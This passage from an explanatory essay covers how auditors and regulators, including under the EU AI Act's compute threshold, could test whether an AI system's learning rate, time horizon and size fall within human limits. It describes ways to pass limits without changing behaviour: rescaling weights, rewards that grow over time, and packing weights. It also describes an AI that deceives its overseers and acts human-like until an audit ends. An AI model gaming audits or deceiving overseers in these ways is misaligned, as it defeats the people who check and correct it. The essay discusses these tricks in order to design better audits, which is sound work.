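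A perfect player would be right 67.8% of the time. The 46 people who completed all 100 of their games were right about 61% of the time, and the best language models did about as well. Several models drew conclusions as well as people or better when they could reason at length before answering. But all the models were worse than people at choosing which buttons to press, and the difference was statistically significant for all but one. Longer reasoning closed much more of the gap in drawing conclusions (10.9 percentage points on average) than in choosing buttons (3.0 points).

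The researchers then fitted one behavioural model to both people and language models. One setting describes memory. At zero, all evidence counts equally. Values on one side of zero give more weight to early evidence, making the player stubborn, while values on the other side give more weight to recent evidence, making the player forgetful. Other settings describe how closely choices follow the player's beliefs, biases towards particular buttons, and how the player handles blocked buttons. Guiomar and colleagues report that longer reasoning moved the language models' settings towards the human range, both for accumulating evidence and for turning beliefs into choices.

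This is better evidence of similarity than an equal score because it compares several parts of the process separately. But Guiomar and colleagues warn that similar behaviour may not be enough to show that people and language models use the same computations. They also looked inside gpt-oss-20b, a model with public weights, and found activity that followed the changing beliefs predicted by the fitted model. That makes a similar process more plausible, although a network can contain information it doesn't use when choosing.

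### Will the match hold elsewhere?

If a machine's fitted settings agree with people's in one task, it passes the effect test for its choices in that task. Whether it would behave like people in another task depends partly on why the settings agree. Guiomar and colleagues note that training language models on human behaviour can lead them to make human-like choices. A machine that matches people because it has learned to imitate records of their choices may stop matching them in situations the records don't cover.

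Testing the machine on several tasks would make an accidental match with people less likely than comparing a single number. People's average learning rate was 0.22 with the butterflies and 0.77 with the boxes. If a machine's rate changed by a similar amount between the two tasks, without training on either, it would be adapting to them as people do.

Even a broad set of tasks would leave out the situations that matter most for sympathy. People in an experiment can usually affect only a few others, but a powerful AGI might affect millions. A person and a machine might both value another's happiness at 0.6 of their own, and both lose 50 units of pride if they break a promise. If breaking it would give one unit of happiness to each of ten people, the gain from sympathy is 6, so both keep the promise. If it would do the same for a million people, the gain is 600,000. A machine that adds up everyone's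 happiness would break the promise, but the person might still keep it, because human sympathy doesn't reliably grow in proportion to the number of people affected. An experiment where choices affect only ten people would not reveal this difference.

The presence of a tester can also hide differences. Byrnes thinks an AGI would find it easier to learn to seem honest than to be honest, because the impression it makes immediately affects how people react. Something similar could happen with generosity. A machine that cares about people and a machine that only wants their approval might both give up $6 so that someone else gets $10. The tester would calculate a w of 0.6 for both, since she has no record of what either would do if nobody could find out.

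## What could an auditor check?

An outside auditor could check more than a tester who only watches a machine's choices, because the developer might have to show her the code too. For example, a developer might ask her to check the claim that its system's learning rate, time horizon and size are within human limits.

### Making the claim testable

An auditor can't check the claim as it stands. For each quantity, she needs a named sample of people, a conversion rule, a tolerance (how much error she will accept), the code, and logs of the values while the machine was running.

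| Part of the claim | Human sample | Conversion rule |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | The 291 people who did the box task, with a range of 0.55 to 0.99 | None needed, if the machine does the same task and she fits the same model |
| Time horizon | Adults who answered a questionnaire about delayed money | 1/k days, measured by the wall clock |
| Size | The 94 Danish brains, with 14.7 to 32.0 billion cortical neurons | Nobody has an agreed one |

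The developer would have to withdraw the part about size, or replace it with something she can count, such as operations per second.

The auditor also has to set the tolerance before she sees the results. Suppose she estimates the machine's learning rate in the box task at 0.97, with a standard error of 0.02. The estimate is below the 0.99 limit, but there is roughly a 16% chance that the true value is above it. A stricter auditor might pass only estimates at least two standard errors inside the limit, which here means 0.95 or lower. Since people's fitted settings can change between sessions, the auditor would also want to test the machine more than once.

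The claim might end up as "in the box task, the system's fitted learning rate was between 0.59 and 0.95 in every weekly test this year". This is much less interesting than the original claim, but the auditor can check whether it's true.

### The value in the file and the value in the machine

Designers usually list a system's settings in a configuration file. Suppose the file gives a behavioural learning rate of 0.3. To find the *effective* value, the one that describes what the running system does, the auditor can use the logs. In one entry, the machine expected a reward of 0.40, received 1, and then expected 0.58. Its effective learning rate was

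(0.58 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.30

which agrees with the file. A year later, after the same expectation and the same reward, the machine's new expectation is only 0.418. The effective rate has fallen to 0.03, although nobody has edited the file. Perhaps, during a year of steady work, the network learned that most surprises are noise and now shrinks each update to a tenth of its configured size.

The time horizon can drift too. It shrinks if new hardware runs the machine faster and nobody adjusts the discount factor. Learning can also make the machine act as if its horizon were longer. For example, a machine with a one-hour horizon might save money for years if it gets a small reward, such as praise, each time it saves. The machine might also grow by keeping notes in a database or running copies of itself, without any change in the number of weights in the file.

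In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes gives four reasons not to rely on interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, to make brain-like AGI safe:

1. People may never understand some of what the machine has learned. His example is the thousands of hard-to-describe habits that a charismatic salesperson uses.
2. If understanding one entry takes careful study, millions of entries will take far too long.
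3. The machine keeps learning as it runs, so its developers would have to keep pausing it to analyse it again.
4. A developer that keeps pausing its machine may lose to a more careless competitor.

He is writing about the machine's knowledge and desires, but the same problems affect any setting the machine has learned for itself. For example, the factor that shrinks each update might depend on thousands of unlabeled weights. Logs help with the third and fourth problems because they record expectations without stopping the machine, but they contain only the quantities somebody thought to record.

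Byrnes also argues that an AGI's upbringing will matter less and less once it is out in the world, just as children who move to a distant city find that different habits suit them better. He thinks its eventual behaviour will depend on its innate disposition, including its reward function, and on the world it lives in. If he is right, an audit before release will soon be out of date for most learned behaviour. The auditor can still check at any time whether anyone has changed the reward function, because it is part of the source code.

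### Passing without changing anything

A badly defined limit may not restrict the developer at all. If a regulator caps the optimiser learning rate, the developer can rescale the network's weights and report a lower rate, as the equivalent one-weight networks showed. Limits on the time horizon and size have similar loopholes.

Suppose the limit on the horizon is 100 days and the developer wants more than five years. It sets the horizon in the file to 77 days, and then makes every reward grow with the calendar, by a factor of e^(t/80) after t days, or about 1.3% a day. For a reward t days away, the two factors combine:

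e^(−t/77) × e^(t/80) = e^(−t/2053)

If the machine always picks the option it values most, it will make the same choices as a machine with ordinary rewards and a horizon of 2,053 days (5.6 years), but an auditor who checked only its discount factor would pass it.

Suppose a size limit applies to the number of stored values, and the machine keeps each weight in 4 bits. The developer can pack four weights into one 16-bit number and report a quarter as many values. The program unpacks them before each calculation, so the network computes exactly what it did before.

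Engineers could use these tricks without bad intentions, since they often rewrite networks to make them faster or more stable. An AI could also find the tricks. Byrnes points out that we want AIs to find clever solutions, and that no principled line separates a clever way of meeting a specification from a loophole in it. If engineers asked an AI to speed up a machine's learning while keeping the configured rate below 0.01, rescaling the weights would be a valid answer.

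The auditor can avoid these three tricks by setting limits on effects. For example, she could offer the machine rewards at different delays and work out its horizon from its choices. The growing rewards would then count towards the result, wherever the developer put them in the code. This works less well for size, because many different sizes can produce the same behaviour.

### Changing one thing at a time

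The auditor could change one setting in the machine and compare the resulting shift in its behaviour with the shift in people who take a drug. This is a stronger check than comparing choices.

Suppose a drug makes volunteers more patient. The auditor lengthens machine A's time horizon until its patience rises by the same amount. In machine B, she turns up a variable that its designers call "serotonin", which affects several settings at once. The table shows invented results.

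| Behaviour | People, before and after the drug | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a larger reward | 50% → 58% | 50% → 58% | 50% → 58% |
| Avoiding an option that has just brought a loss | 60% → 66% | 60% → 60% | 60% → 65% |
| Repeating a choice that has just brought a win | 75% → 75% | 75% → 75% | 75% → 74% |

She chose the size of each change to produce the agreement about waiting, so only the other two behaviours can test the match. Machine A doesn't become better at avoiding losses, so its horizon corresponds to only part of what the drug does. Machine B comes close on both, which is fairly good evidence that its "serotonin" variable has the same role as whatever the drug changes in people.

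That conclusion would apply only to these tasks and to changes of about this size. A larger change could have the opposite effect, as very strong dopamine stimulation did in mice. The test also would not show that the machine is kind.

An auditor can easily run the machine's half of the experiment by starting two identical copies, changing a setting in one, and repeating the comparison thousands of times. The human half is much harder. The pooled estimate of serotonin's effect on discounting was 0.35 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, researchers need about 130 people on the drug and another 130 on a placebo, or fewer if each person takes both. The confidence interval for the estimate ran from 0.02 to 0.67, so a fall in the machine's discounting of either 0.05 or 0.60 human standard deviations would be consistent with it, though the second effect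 is twelve times larger.

Some quantities have no human data to compare with, because nobody can give volunteers ten billion extra neurons or double an innate drive from birth. In most drug studies, volunteers take a single dose, whereas a machine might run with a changed setting for years.

Changing the task is often easier than changing the brain. Researchers can give the same stable and changeable tasks to the machine and to hundreds of healthy people. This tests the machine's effective learning rate, including anything it has learned about when to learn quickly. It doesn't show which part of the machine is responsible for that rate, so the auditor would ideally do both kinds of experiment.

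Both checks could fail with a very capable machine. Byrnes expects that an AI good enough at planning will treat the possibility of programmers shutting it down or editing it as another obstacle to plan around. It might then deceive them so they don't notice anything wrong. If such a machine recognised the audit, it could behave as a human would until the audit ended.

### Ten to the twenty-fifth

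An auditor can count the calculations used to train a model, and regulators already use this number. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose AI model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and so to pose a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations such as additions and multiplications). This threshold was still in the law as of 27 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*.

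The European Commission's (2025) guidelines include an annex on estimating training compute. Developers can base the estimate on the hardware or on the model's architecture, and it has to be accurate to within 30% (PPC Land, *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*).

To use the hardware method, suppose that a developer trains a model for 30 days on 10,000 chips. Each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations per second and achieves 40% of that on average. Thirty days is about 2.6 million seconds, so the total is

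10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁵

For the architecture method, a common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes six operations per weight for each piece of text. With 120 billion weights and 14 trillion pieces of text, this gives

6 × 1.2 × 10¹¹ × 1.4 × 10¹³ ≈ 1.01 × 10²⁵

The two estimates differ by about 3%, so they agree much more closely than researchers' estimates of the number of neurons in the human cortex. Compute has a clear unit, and measuring it doesn't require measuring people or converting a chemical into a setting. Rescaling the weights or making the rewards grow hardly affects it. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the rules also count the compute used to generate synthetic data, so a developer can't leave out the work of a large model that writes training material for a smaller one.

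Compute is only an indirect measure of what a model can do. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, supports using it "for now" as an imperfect measure that firms can easily track. It argues that the amount of training data would be a worse measure because data quality matters more. It also calls for an alternative based on capabilities, but acknowledges that benchmarks quickly become too easy and that nobody has standardised them.

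The threshold could miss a brain-like AGI. If Carlsmith is right that 10¹⁵ operations per second are probably enough to do what a brain does, then 18 years of brain activity takes about 5.7 × 10²³ operations. A machine that learned as efficiently as a person could therefore reach an adult's abilities with about one eighteenth of the compute that triggers the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model because of its capabilities or impact, but someone would have to notice those first.

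Other critics think the threshold covers too many models. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted to raise it to reduce the burden on local firms. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported revising it and letting developers rebut the presumption. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the guidelines let a developer contest the presumption by showing that the model's actual capabilities don't present a systemic risk.

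The Commission must amend the threshold when technical progress requires it. In February 2026 an internal list of its priorities included a review, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, even though tens of models were likely to pass 10²⁵ in the following months (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026).

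The Commission's enforcement powers over these models took effect on 2 August 2026, and on 29 August its AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, some of them about safety and outside evaluations. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate a model itself, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets it appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. Draft procedural rules also covered access to the model's weights and the computers that run it, according to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*.

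So an auditor in Europe might get much of the access that the walk-through requires. She would have less help deciding what to measure. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide last updated in October 2026, notes that the Commission had not yet asked for technical standards for general-purpose models. She would also have few colleagues. The evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers were about to take effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

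### When a rough limit is worth having

A limit can be useful even if nobody agrees on the exact conversion, as long as it is far enough outside the human range. Estimates of the number of synapses in a human brain differ by a factor of ten, and the choice between counting weights and counting connections might add another factor of a thousand or more. A machine with 10²⁰ weights would be above the human range on any of these counts. An auditor who saw that number, or a time horizon of 10,000 years, would have good reason to ask the developer what it was for. A limit also makes developers record the values and keep logs, which investigators would want after an accident.

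Roughly speaking, a model that crosses the EU threshold attracts extra duties and closer attention, but a model below it is not certified as safe. Calling a machine "within human limits" is riskier because it sounds like a safety certificate. The machine could pass on three quantities and fail on a fourth, or have a combination of values that no person has ever had, and the public would still take the label to mean that it was human in the ways that matter.

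Whether limits on settings do more good than harm depends largely on whether developers keep running other safety tests. Suppose that 10 out of 100 designs are dangerous, that the limits would catch 3 of the 10, and that the other tests would catch half of the dangerous designs they examined. With the other tests alone, 5 dangerous designs get through. If developers use both, the average falls to 3.5. But if designs that pass the limits can skip the other tests, 7 get through, which is worse than having no limits.
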